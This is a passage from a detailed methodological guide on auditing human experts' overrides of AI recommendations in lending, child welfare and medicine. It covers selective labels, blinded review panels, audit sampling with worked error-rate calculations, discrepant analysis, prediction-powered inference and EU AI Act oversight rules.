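*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states the assumptions needed for an exact estimate. Among cases with the same record, whether the outcome is visible must be unrelated to what the outcome would be. Every kind of case must also have a real chance of a visible outcome. If the decision-maker knows more than the record contains, the paper can give only a range of possible values.

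The second assumption can fail even when the record is complete. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard adjustments for selective labels often don't work, even if the experts had no information beyond the record. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, there are no test results from similar patients to use in the adjustment. The adjustment is therefore least useful where experts all make the same decision, which is where a shared error would do the most damage.

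### Randomizing who sees the AI's advice

A hospital or lender can avoid much of this guesswork by randomly choosing the cases in which experts see the AI's output. An expert still makes every decision. D’Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for analyzing such trials, which they demonstrated on criminal justice data. Here it is with invented figures for 1,000 loan applications in each group:

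| Group | Approved | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers without AI advice | 600 | 48 | 552 |
| Officers with AI advice | 700 | 63 | 637 |

Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, but random assignment makes the total number of good borrowers about the same in both groups. So if officers with AI advice approved 85 more good borrowers, they must have wrongly refused about 85 fewer, whatever the total is.

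The advice therefore led to 15 more defaults and 85 fewer wrongful refusals. Whether this is an improvement depends on c, the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to the cost of a default:

change in total cost = 15 − 85c

The advice helped if a wrongful refusal is half as bad as a default, but did harm if a wrongful refusal is only a tenth as bad. The two effects balance when c is about 0.18. The lender and the applicants may well choose different values of c. D'Amour notes that the lender loses money on defaults, which it can see, while applicants bear most of the harm from wrongful refusals, which nobody can see.

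The method assumes that an applicant's behavior depends only on whether the loan was approved, not on how the officer reached the decision. This assumption seems reasonable for loans but is less safe in a hospital, where a doctor who has seen a warning may watch a patient more closely without changing the treatment.

A trial like this shows whether advice improves decisions, but an evaluator of overrides also wants to know what would have happened without the overrides. Suppose the AI recommended approving 760 of the applications in the second group. The officers approved 660 of those and refused the other 100. Of the 660 approved borrowers, 40 defaulted. The officers also approved 40 applicants whom the AI would have refused, and 23 of those defaulted.

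The last figure directly tests one kind of override. More than half of the loans that officers made against the AI's advice defaulted. The 100 refusals are harder to judge. The AI alone would have had between 40 defaults, if all those applicants would have repaid, and 140, if none would have. Each refusal could count as one default against the AI or one wrongful refusal in its favor, so the possible costs span a range of 100 × (1 + c). This range widens as experts override approvals more often.

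The first group can narrow this range slightly. Suppose the AI would also have approved 760 applicants in the first group, and 46 of them received loans from the officers and defaulted. Since the two groups are alike, at least 46 of the 760 applicants in the second group would probably have defaulted too. That shrinks the range to between 46 and 140, though it still doesn't show which refusals were right.

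Without randomization, evaluators can easily credit a decision with an outcome it didn't cause. Singh and colleagues admit that their early work linked outcomes to clinicians' actions in ways that "would not survive a causal-inference review".

### When the outcome measures the wrong thing

Complete outcome data doesn't help if the outcome is a poor proxy for what the decision was meant to achieve. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) summarizes a well-known example from Obermeyer and colleagues (2019). A care program for patients with complex illnesses used predicted healthcare costs to decide who needed help most. In the United States, care for Black patients often costs considerably less than care for white patients with similar needs. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately may therefore put a healthier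 white patient ahead of a sicker Black patient.

Suppose a nurse notices this and overrides the algorithm to enroll a Black patient with severe diabetes. A year later, an evaluator sees that the patient's costs were low, as the algorithm predicted, and marks the override as a mistake, even though the nurse was right about how sick the patient was. This error is easy to miss because a cost figure from a billing system looks more objective than a nurse's opinion.

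Child welfare has a similar problem. Several hotline tools predict whether a child will be removed from home. According to *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), placement in foster care is known only for reports that workers chose to investigate, so this outcome is selective. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that many children at risk need help but not removal. If a worker investigates and the agency arranges treatment for a parent's addiction, the child may stay safely at home. The outcome is then labeled "no placement", as it would be if the child had never been in danger. Removal is also a professional decision and may reflect some of the same habits as the decision to investigate.

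Random mistakes in outcome labels can also make a system look less accurate for one group than another when it isn't. Suppose a system is right in 95% of cases for both younger and older patients, but the labels are randomly wrong for 10% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones. Measured against these labels, the system's accuracy is 86% for younger patients and 77% for older ones. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* makes this point and cites research on chest X-ray collections in which the oldest patients had the noisiest labels. An evaluator could easily mistake such a gap in measured accuracy for bias in the system.

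*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, calls for dataset makers to document who chose the labels and how the labels were generated, and to flag proxies such as cost. Someone evaluating overrides can test an outcome measure by asking whether a good decision could score badly on it, as the nurse's did.

### Using expert decisions only where experts agree

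De-Arteaga and colleagues propose handling both missing and misleading outcomes by using the experts' decision as the label where experts appear to agree, and the recorded outcome everywhere else. Outcomes can mislead because a rule such as "investigate when a parent has a history of drug abuse" may be sound even if few of those cases end in foster care.

Usually only one expert has seen each case, so the evaluator can't count votes. The method estimates agreement indirectly:

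1. Train a model to predict what an expert would decide in each case.
2. Select the cases where it predicts one decision with very high probability, for example at least 95%.
3. Check that the prediction does not depend on one or two people. For each expert, estimate how much the prediction would change if that expert's past decisions counted slightly more, and drop cases where a few experts have most of the influence.
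4. Label the remaining cases with the experts' decision and all other cases with the outcome.

The third step is needed because experts rarely receive cases at random. If one person works every night shift, the model may predict decisions on night-time calls with high confidence just because that person is consistent.

The method suits selective labels because it learns from near-unanimous refusals, which the usual adjustments can't handle. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that earlier work by Lakkaraju and colleagues and by Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between experts to evaluate a model, while their method uses agreement between experts to train one. They tested it on decisions at a child maltreatment hotline. Workers consistently treated some cases as high-risk that a model trained on foster care placements did not, and training on the combined labels significantly improved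 precision on those cases.

That result does not show that the workers were right about the cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the combined labels are at least as accurate overall as the recorded outcomes if, in the selected cases, the experts' decisions match the real aim at least as often as the outcomes do. No test on the log can establish that this condition holds. Suppose workers agree on 200 of 1,000 reports, and the outcome labels are wrong for 60 of those 200. If the workers are wrong about 20, switching to their decisions leaves 40 fewer wrong labels. If they all learned a rule that is wrong half the time, they are wrong about 100, and switching adds 40 wrong labels.

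The high threshold gives some protection. In the earlier example of a heart drug for patients over 80, 70% of clinicians wrongly chose referral. That is well below the 95% threshold, so the method would have used outcomes instead of their decisions. It would also use outcomes where a bias makes experts somewhat harsher towards one group but doesn't make the decision nearly automatic.

Entrenchment can remove this protection. In that example, support for referral rose to 85% after clinicians started seeing advice to refer. If half of the remaining dissenters gave in after each further round of retraining, agreement would reach 92.5% and then 96%, and the method would then count the error as expert consensus. Evaluators should therefore estimate agreement from decisions experts made before they saw any AI advice.

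De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often a model trained on the experts' decisions flags members of different demographic groups. A large gap is a reason to look more closely, though it can't show whether the experts were biased. They also describe an alternative in which the system gives no recommendation when experts agree. This avoids presenting the experts' own belief to them as independent confirmation.

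### What a panel should not see

When outcomes are missing or misleading, the evaluator can ask other experts to judge the case. This helps only if they judge it independently of both the AI and the expert who made the override.

*Blinding* means hiding information that could sway the reviewers. They should not see the AI's output, because they may drift towards it as the Greek teachers did with harsh marks. They also should not see the first expert's decision, because some will defer to a colleague who met the patient, while others will look for faults because they know somebody is checking the case. Reviewers should record their own answers before seeing one another's, because one confident reviewer can sway the other two.

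An override is hard to hide from reviewers who are asked whether it was appropriate. The evaluator can instead ask them what should be done for the patient, then compare their answers with both the recommendation and the override. The reviewers would receive the record as it stood just before the decision, without the recommendation or any later notes, since the notes usually reveal what the doctor did.

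Blinding can't supply facts that are missing from the record. If a patient told the clinician that she had stopped taking her tablets, and the clinician didn't write it down, a panel that reads only the chart may unanimously agree with the AI and be wrong. Blinding also can't remove beliefs that the panel shares with the first expert. A larger panel doesn't help with those, but reviewers from another hospital or specialty might.

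### The knee X-ray study

Even a carefully blinded panel may not give a firm answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) scored the same human decisions against two reference standards and reached a different conclusion with each.

In one study, Hungarian high-school students with no medical training judged whether knee X-rays showed arthritis. The 51 students who completed the study each judged 50 images twice, once with an AI's help and once without, in random order and 28 days apart. In the AI session, they gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, its confidence and a map of the image areas that had influenced that answer. The AI was deliberately mediocre. It matched the labels in the public collection that supplied the images on 35 of the 50, missing eight cases of arthritis and raising seven false alarms.

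The students' accuracy against those labels rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

A board-certified radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, the arthritis scale from the previous section. They could not see the public labels, the AI's predictions, the students' answers or each other's grades. Baltay and colleagues mixed in ten extra images, chosen to include more borderline knees, so that the readers would not expect every knee to be clearly healthy or clearly arthritic. If all three readers agreed on whether a knee was arthritic, their answer stood. They discussed the other knees in a meeting.

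The panel gave 23 of the 50 images a grade of 1, meaning doubtful arthritis. None of the images had this grade in the public labels, because the researchers had excluded grade 1 images when choosing the set. Of the 25 knees labeled healthy, the panel called 14 doubtful and five arthritic. Of the 25 labeled arthritic, it called nine doubtful and none healthy.

The table shows the AI's effect under each scoring method. An odds ratio above 1 means students were more likely to be right with the AI's help, and a p-value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

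| Reference standard | Images | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels | 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Panel, doubtful knees left out | 27 | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| Panel, doubtful knees counted as healthy | 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, doubtful knees counted as arthritic | 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |
| Public labels, without the panel's doubtful knees | 27 | 1.14 | 0.087 |

The last row shows no significant benefit under the public labels on the 27 clearer images either, so most of the change in the second row came from dropping the doubtful images, not from correcting labels. The apparent benefit was concentrated on those doubtful images, where students switched to the public label 116 times after seeing the AI's answer and away from it 26 times. The AI had learned from labels in the same collection, so the students may have picked up the collection's conventions for borderline knees from its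 answers.

A benefit was still possible under the panel's standard. Accuracy on the 27 images rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the improvement was significant in two secondary tests (p = 0.037 and p = 0.046). But those accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because 21 of the 27 knees were arthritic and a student who called every knee arthritic would have scored 77.8%.

Baltay and colleagues also counted how often students accepted or rejected the AI's answer, and from those counts one can work out three measures used in the earlier sections:

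| Measure | Public labels, 50 images | Panel, 27 images |
|---|---|---|
| Override sensitivity | 48% | 65% |
| False override rate | 27% | 15% |
| Overrides that mark a real error | 43% | 56% |

Most overrides were mistakes according to the public labels, but most were justified according to the panel. The two columns cover different sets of images, so part of the difference comes from removing the hard cases. Still, an evaluator who had only one column could not tell that the other points to the opposite conclusion.

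Other findings were just as unstable. When students wrongly accepted the AI's answer, they either mainly missed arthritis or mainly saw it in healthy knees, depending on how the researchers counted the doubtful images. Extraverted students were significantly less accurate when scored against the public labels, but when they were scored against the panel, the association was no longer significant and its direction reversed.

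The study is therefore good evidence that conclusions about human reliance on AI can depend on the reference standard. It does not show that the panel was right and the public labels wrong. Agreement among the three readers before their meeting was low, with a kappa of 0.18 on the full scale and 0.38 on whether a knee was arthritic, although 84% of their grades were within one step of each other. Some images with identical initial grades received different final ones. The panel's grades were also more severe on average than the public labels, so the panel may simply have had a lower threshold. The students were not clinicians, and experts might respond to the AI differently.

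### Panels that check labels or AI outputs

The public chest X-ray labels from the previous section contain a simpler kind of error, because the software that extracted them from written reports sometimes misread the text. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) show that the software assigned a pneumonia label to a report that found nothing "to suggest pneumonia". They had two board-certified radiologists review labels from two large collections and found substantial disagreement.

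A panel is well suited to catching errors like this because a radiologist needs only the image or the report. But the reviewers saw the existing label before answering "agree" or "disagree". If that made them more inclined to accept borderline labels, there were more errors than they reported. Rafferty and Rajan also recommend keeping uncertain findings as a separate category, which the knee study supports.

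In *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the reviewers could see the classifications of the AI they were evaluating. Screening staff in eastern Taiwan photographed the mouths of 602 people, and the AI classified its findings as green, yellow or red, where red meant the person should see a specialist. Three oral surgery specialists then examined all 4,283 usable images, and their consensus became the reference standard.

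The AI marked 68 lesions red, and the specialists confirmed 12 of them as high-risk. They also found four high-risk lesions that the AI had not marked red, which gives the AI a sensitivity of 75% (12 of 16). They rejected the other 56 red flags, so they were not approving whatever the AI produced.

Missed lesions are a bigger concern, because a specialist who sees that the AI found nothing may look less carefully. If both overlook a lesion, the AI's output counts as correct. If four more lesions were missed this way, the real sensitivity would be 60%. Researchers call this problem *incorporation bias*, because the output under test has become part of the standard used to judge it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have overstated agreement between the AI and the specialists. Few patients had biopsies, so the study had no firmer standard for comparison.

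The specialists' initial agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.92, compared with 0.18 for the blinded knee panel. This does not make the oral panel the better standard, because over 90% of the oral images showed no lesion and the specialists had all seen the same AI classifications. The cases they agreed on were also easier. Among cases where all three specialists agreed at first, 10 of 22 red flags were correct (45%), but after the consensus meeting settled the others, the figure was 12 of 68 (18%). Keeping only the unanimous cases would have made the AI's red flags look more than twice as reliable.

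### Which source suits which decision

The choice depends mainly on whether the outcome is visible after either decision, and whether the facts that matter are in the record.

| Kind of decision | Most useful check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer emerges whatever the expert decides, as when every patient later has a biopsy | Downstream outcome | The outcome may be a poor measure of what the decision was for |
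| The outcome is visible after only one choice, as with loans, bail and diagnostic tests | Comparison of strict and lenient experts who receive similar cases | It can't reach beyond the most lenient expert |
| The expert chooses between treatments, and each patient receives only one | Random choice of the cases in which experts see the AI's advice | It gives an average effect and doesn't label single overrides |
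| Everything relevant is in an image or document | Blinded panel that can answer "indeterminate" | Reviewers may share the first expert's training and thresholds |
| The expert relied on something said or seen in person | Recorded reasons, with outcomes where they exist | A panel lacks the deciding fact, and experts may misstate their reasons |
| Experts nearly always refuse, so almost no outcomes exist | A small trial of the refused option, if it is safe and ethical | It is slow and expensive, and some refusals are too well founded to test |

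Expert-consistency labels could fill the gap in the last row without a trial, but only where we have an outside reason to think the experts are right.

Many decisions fit more than one row. One example is the heart-failure patient whose clinician chose a referral over an SGLT2 inhibitor. A blinded panel could check the patient's kidney results and potassium level and judge whether the drug was safe to start. A randomized comparison could test whether showing clinicians such recommendations keeps similar patients out of hospital. Neither would reveal that the patient had refused another tablet, unless the clinician wrote it down.

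## Auditing an override-based evaluation

A hospital can't send every recommendation to a blinded panel or wait for every outcome, but it can check a sample each quarter. The sample has to include outputs that experts accepted, because an override log treats all of those as correct. An audit could follow these steps:

1. Close the quarter's log and count the overrides, using the same definition each time.
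2. Draw one random sample from the overridden outputs and another from the accepted ones.
3. Have blinded reviewers judge what should have been done in each case.
4. Scale the results up to the whole log.
5. Compare patient groups and sites, and look for errors that the reviewers themselves may share.
6. Write down how the reviewers reached their labels, and keep the original log unchanged.

### A worked example

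Suppose the quarter's log contains 10,000 outputs, of which experts overrode 1,000. Reviewers judge 200 from each group.

| | Overridden | Accepted | Whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Reviewed | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Found wrong | 140 (70%) | 10 (5%) | |
| Estimated wrong outputs | 700 | 450 | 1,150 |
| Estimated correct outputs | 300 | 8,550 | 8,850 |

The estimated error rate is 1,150 ÷ 10,000, or 11.5%. Override sensitivity is 700 ÷ 1,150, or 61%, and the false override rate is 300 ÷ 8,850, or 3.4%. Dividing the 150 errors found by the 400 reviews would overstate the error rate, because overridden outputs make up half the sample but only a tenth of the log.

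The override rate of 10% is close to the estimated error rate only because the 300 mistaken overrides happen to partly offset the 450 errors that experts accepted. A developer who trained on the log would still have about 750 wrong labels.

To find the margin of error, take each group's share of the log, square it, and multiply by p(1 − p) ÷ n, where p is the share found wrong and n is the number reviewed:

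overridden: 0.1² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200 = 0.0000105

accepted: 0.9² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200 = 0.0001924

The square root of the sum is 1.42 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 2.8 points, so the error rate probably lies between 8.7% and 14.3%.

About 95% of that uncertainty comes from the accepted outputs, because each one in the sample represents 45 in the log, while each overridden output represents five. The most efficient split makes each group's number of reviews proportional to its share of the log times √(p(1 − p)). Here, that means reviewing 324 accepted outputs and 76 overridden ones, which reduces the margin to 2.4 points. An equal split would need about 554 reviews to reach the same margin. The hospital won't know p in advance, but it can estimate it from the previous quarter's figures.

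Moving reviews away from the overridden outputs makes the estimate of override accuracy less precise. If 70% of the reviewed overrides mark real errors, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 200 reviews and about 10 with 76. A hospital that mainly wants to know how much it can trust an individual override should keep the larger sample.

Override sensitivity is much less certain than the error rate. Ten errors in 200 accepted outputs are compatible with a true rate from 2.7% to 9.0%, which puts sensitivity between about 46% and 74%. Comparisons between quarters are also rough, because with 200 reviews per group each quarter, the error rate would have to change by about four points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Pooling four quarters halves the margin of error from 2.8 to 1.4 points.

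These margins assume that the reviewers are right. If they wrongly fault 2% of the correct outputs that experts accepted, about 175 of the 450 apparent missed errors are correct outputs, and override sensitivity is 72% instead of 61%. The audit also takes 200 hours of reviewer time if three reviewers each spend ten minutes on each of 400 cases.

### Why rechecking only the disagreements misleads

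A hospital short of reviewers might check only the overrides. Medical laboratories have long used a similar shortcut, called *discrepant analysis* or discrepant resolution. Researchers compare a new test with an established but imperfect one, and use a third test only where the two disagree. They assume that both tests are right wherever the results agree.

*The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) criticized this practice in evaluations of DNA tests for chlamydia. The practice makes the new test look better than it is, even if the third test is perfect. Others replied that it had little effect on estimates of specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative. *Discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 1999) disputed this and called the method unscientific.

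The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives an example with 220 people, of whom 51 have a disease. The new test finds 44 of the 51, a sensitivity of 86.3%. The new and old tests disagree about nine people, and a perfect third test agrees with the new one in eight of those cases. If researchers use the third test's results on those nine people to correct the old test's, 46 people appear to have the disease and the new test appears to have found 45 of them, or 97.8%. The correction doesn't change the results for the six people with the disease whom both tests missed, or for the one healthy person both tests called ill.

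Agreement between the tests also appears to rise, from 95.9% to 99.5%. The procedure cannot lower agreement, because it turns disagreements into agreements and never the reverse. The FDA points out that agreement would rise even if the disagreements were resolved by coin flip.

An override is a disagreement between the AI and the expert, so the hospital's log has the same problem:

| How the evaluator scores the AI | Apparent accuracy |
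|---|---|
| Counts every override as an AI error | 90% |
| Reviews the overrides and corrects the 300 mistaken ones | 93% |
| Flips a coin for each override | About 95% |
| Reviews samples of overridden and accepted outputs | 88.5% |

Reviewing only the overrides would also make override sensitivity look like 100%, because the count would include only errors that experts had caught.

*Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions*, from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, includes a small simulation in which an AI's measured score was first too low and then, after correction, slightly too high. The AI was slightly less accurate than the human coders and found 77% of the relevant texts. Measured against the coders' combined labels, it seemed to find only 63%, because the coders made mistakes too. After the researchers replaced those labels with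 the true answer wherever the AI disagreed with them, it seemed to find 79%. This is weak evidence by itself, since the simulation was a single run with 100 texts, and for a more accurate AI the corrected figure matched the true one.

Laboratories still recalculate results in this way. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reported that agreement on positive results had "improved" to 95.3% after an investigation of 62 disagreements, 34 of which could not be resolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* is a better model because it reports what further tests found without using them to recalculate performance. A hospital can report its findings from reviewed overrides in the same way.

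The FDA says it knows of no scientifically valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the disagreements, so evaluators also have to check at least some of the cases where the two sources agree. One newer method seems to need very little checking. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* evaluated an updated model by reviewing only 307 of 4,302 episodes. It estimated the model's specificity at 87.5%, compared with 88.9% in a separate validation.

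However, the method fills the gap with a statistical model, and uncertainty about the model's inputs widened the margin of error. To use a similar method on an override log, the hospital would need to know how often the AI and the expert are both wrong, which it can't learn without reviewing accepted outputs. The FDA also warns that different statistical models can fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates of accuracy.

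### Using the whole log to sharpen a small sample

The log can still make the audit more precise. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* in 2023 to combine many cheap, possibly biased labels with a small set of trusted ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that works like this for a log:

estimated error rate = λ × (override rate in the log) + average of (review result − λ × override label)

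The average covers the reviewed cases. A review result is 1 if the output was wrong and 0 if it was right. An override label is 1 if the expert overrode the output and 0 if the expert accepted it. The parameter λ determines how much the estimate relies on the override labels.

Suppose reviewers judge 400 outputs drawn at random from the whole log, with the same error rates as before. They will see about 40 overridden outputs, 12 of them correct, and 360 accepted outputs, 18 of them wrong. With λ = 1, the first estimate of the error rate is the log's override rate, 10%. Adding the 18 errors that experts accepted and subtracting the 12 correct outputs that they overrode gives a correction of (18 − 12) ÷ 400, or 1.5 points, which raises the estimate to 11.5%.

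The correction removes the bias in the override labels for any fixed λ, but the choice of λ affects the margin of error. With yes-or-no labels, the best value is the difference between the error rates of overridden and accepted outputs, here 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65. That gives a margin of 2.5 points, compared with 3.1 from the 400 reviews alone. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses such gains as an *effective sample size*, the number of reviews that would give the same margin without the override labels, which is about 640 here.

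That is about as good as the earlier audit with 324 accepted outputs and 76 overridden ones. A hospital whose only readily available label is the override therefore gains little from the newer method. It could gain much more by combining overrides with the expert's stated reason, the time spent and an AI judge's score. If the combined label explained 70% of the variation in errors, 400 reviews would give about as precise an estimate as 1,330 reviews without it.

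The calculation assumes that the reviewed cases and the rest of the log come from the same population, and the usual margins of error become unreliable when there are few reviews. Auditors who choose which cases to review next based on results so far need a method built for that. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume earlier answers don't affect the sampling plan.

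Treating all 10,000 override labels as trusted would be far worse. The margin would shrink to 0.6 points around an estimate of 10%, and the interval would exclude the 11.5% that the audit found. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who plan studies this way overestimate what they can detect and collect too few trusted labels. Prediction-powered inference also can't correct the reviewers' mistakes. If the reviewers share the experts' mistakes, the estimate will reflect them too, however narrow its interval.

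### Comparing patient groups

The hospital should compare override rates between patient groups only among patients who are about equally ill. Suppose experts override 5% of recommendations for mild cases and 20% for severe ones in both groups. If 20% of group A's cases are severe and 60% of group B's are, the overall override rates are 8% and 14%. The gap disappears when the hospital compares mild and severe cases separately.

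The measure of severity should be independent of the experts' judgment. A lab result is safer than a clinician's grade, which may already understate illness in one group, as the arthritis scale did for Black patients' knee pain. Override rates also miss errors that the AI and the experts share, so the auditors have to review accepted outputs in each group. Reviews of diagnostic AI also recommend breaking results down by group. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, describe checking whether missed cases and false alarms differ systematically between demographic groups.

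Small samples are the main obstacle. With 200 reviewed acceptances per group and 5% of them wrong, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 4.3 percentage points, so one group could have a much higher rate of missed errors without the audit detecting it. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) proposes using trusted labels from related groups to better predict each group's errors from labels that are easier to collect. In a large annotation study, this substantially narrowed the confidence intervals where trusted labels were scarce. The hospital would still need some trusted labels from every group.

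Paired cases test the experts more directly. The hospital writes two versions of a fictitious chart that differ only in one detail, such as the patient's race, and attaches the same AI recommendation to both. Each expert sees one version, chosen at random, because seeing both would reveal the purpose. The experiment with Greek teachers likewise randomized whether a score was described as coming from an AI or from a colleague.

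If two versions of a case differ in only one detail, a difference in their override rates shows that the detail affected experts' decisions, even if nobody knows whether the recommendation was right. But the test needs many responses. Suppose experts override 15% of recommendations for one version and 21% for the other. With 300 responses to each version, the 95% margin of error on that 6-point difference would be 6.1 points, so the difference could still be due to chance. With 600 responses each, the margin would be 4.3 points.

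Comparing a pair of cases that differ in one detail reveals only the effect of that detail. For example, changing only a defendant's race on paper would not expose a judge who treats defendants with out-of-state addresses more harshly. Written charts also leave out the conversation in which a doctor may give one patient's account of pain less weight than another's. Some details, such as age, can change which treatment is right, so reviewers must first agree that the detail being varied should make no difference.

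### Planting known errors

Planted cases measure override sensitivity and the false override rate without a review panel, because the auditors know which outputs are wrong. Most of the evidence on this method comes from research. Researchers usually call accepting wrong advice *over-reliance* and rejecting correct advice *under-reliance*. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured one or both. Participants were novices in 20 of them, and only two involved people experienced in the subject or with AI. Measurements from the hospital's own staff are therefore much more useful than figures from this literature.

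The hospital would need about 100 planted errors, or two each for 50 clinicians, to measure an override sensitivity of 60% to within ten points. It also needs to include correct outputs among the test cases, both to measure false overrides and to keep clinicians from rejecting every output they suspect is a test.

Planting a wrong dose in a real patient's chart would be dangerous, so clinicians should judge fictitious patients, as in the intensive care simulation described earlier. They may pay more attention in a simulation than at the end of a shift, which would make override sensitivity look too high. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the AI's own. The hospital can reduce that problem by reusing AI errors found in earlier audits, including ones that clinicians accepted. But auditors can't plant an error they don't recognize, and they may mistake a correct recommendation for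 an error. If everyone involved wrongly believes that patients over 80 should not receive a certain drug, the auditors will plant recommendations to prescribe it as errors and score clinicians who reject them as correct.

### Looking beyond the local practice

A belief common in one hospital may be rare elsewhere. Fazilati and colleagues warn that diagnostic models can look reliable in the hospital where developers tested them and then fail at other sites or with other equipment. If clinicians at one site override 40% of recommendations for a drug and clinicians at similar sites override 12%, the first site probably has an unusual habit, unusual patients or a problem with the software. To find out which, auditors should check that the sites use the same software version and display, compare similar patients, and give reviewers a mix of cases from the different sites with the site names removed.

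Comparing sites can't reveal a habit they all share. National guidelines provide another check, but experts may have good reasons to depart from them, just as prescribers in Riyadh often had good reasons to override alerts that were correct under the alert system's rules. Guidelines can also be out of date, or based on the same studies from which clinicians learned the habit. When experts often depart from a guideline, the hospital should look at their reasons and at outcomes before deciding whether the guideline or the experts' practice needs correcting.

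Reviewers from outside the local practice can help with both problems. A hospital could send 100 accepted outputs to its own reviewers and to reviewers in another region. If the local group faults five and the outside group faults those five and seven more, the seven are worth discussing. Some may reveal a local habit, while others may reflect something the outsiders don't know, such as that the nearest specialist is four hours away. Outside reviewers who trained in the same specialty may still share its habits, so it can help to include someone from a related field, such as a pharmacist or kidney specialist who may question decisions that cardiologists take for granted.

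### Recommendations that have disappeared

None of these samples will include advice the system no longer gives. Singh and colleagues report that, in their work with clinicians, some recommendations "gradually disappeared" because the people overriding them could not carry them out. They propose occasionally showing low-ranked recommendations again, but have not reported a trial of this.

To check for lost advice, the hospital could run the old version of the system on current cases, without showing clinicians the results, and list the cases where it makes a recommendation that the new version omits. Reviewers would then judge a random sample of these cases without knowing which version recommended what. This check doesn't change the advice doctors see, so it avoids the objection that randomly varying that advice would damage their trust.

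If reviewers examine 60 dropped recommendations and find none that should have been made, the standard rule of dividing three by the number checked gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share of dropped recommendations that were right. If they find 20, the system has probably stopped giving some sound advice, and the hospital should show that advice to clinicians again for a trial period and support those who need help following it. The check can't find recommendations that neither version made. It also depends on the reviewers' judgment more than most checks do, because no patient received the advice, so no outcome can show that the reviewers were wrong.

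### What to write down

Without a record of how the labels were made, a later evaluator can't tell whether a change in the score came from the AI or from the method, though the record won't detect an error by itself. For each audit, the record should state how the hospital chose the cases, who reviewed them, what they could see, what question they answered and how they settled disagreements. It should keep each reviewer's original answer as well as the final label.

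The FDA recommends that test developers explain why they chose a particular standard of comparison and describe its weaknesses. It also asks for results by site and by relevant clinical and demographic group. Developers should not drop unclear results. Where it makes sense, they can report performance twice, counting unclear results once as positive and once as negative. The knee X-ray study did this with doubtful knees.

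Even complete documentation can describe a bad standard. A hospital could accurately record that the three local doctors who made every label all trained in the same department and always agreed. Their labels could still be wrong, but a reader would at least know what to check.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people the power to override but does not require anyone to validate their overrides. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and medicine. According to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, the people overseeing such a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output in any particular situation. The article does not mention the opposite problem of experts rejecting sound advice, and it sets no standard for judging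 whether an override was right.

For biometric identification systems, the EU AI Act also requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. A second check catches independent mistakes better than errors that both people share.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes this as an ongoing duty to keep records, alongside separate duties on data quality (Article 10) and accuracy (Article 15). An audit could use these logs, but Article 12 does not specifically require them to record each override, the expert's reason for it or the expert's first judgment.

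A developer who trains on overrides may face indirect duties. The data-quality rules would apply to the overrides as training data, and Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk of biased outputs feeding back into those systems. A regulator could reasonably ask the developer how it knows that the overrides were right. Neither the data-quality rules nor Article 15 requires the developer to review a sample of accepted outputs or check experts' decisions in any other way.

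These duties don't yet apply to high-risk systems because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the deadline for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The deadline for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law is now August 2, 2028. The National Law Review lists credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second, so many clinical systems have the later deadline.

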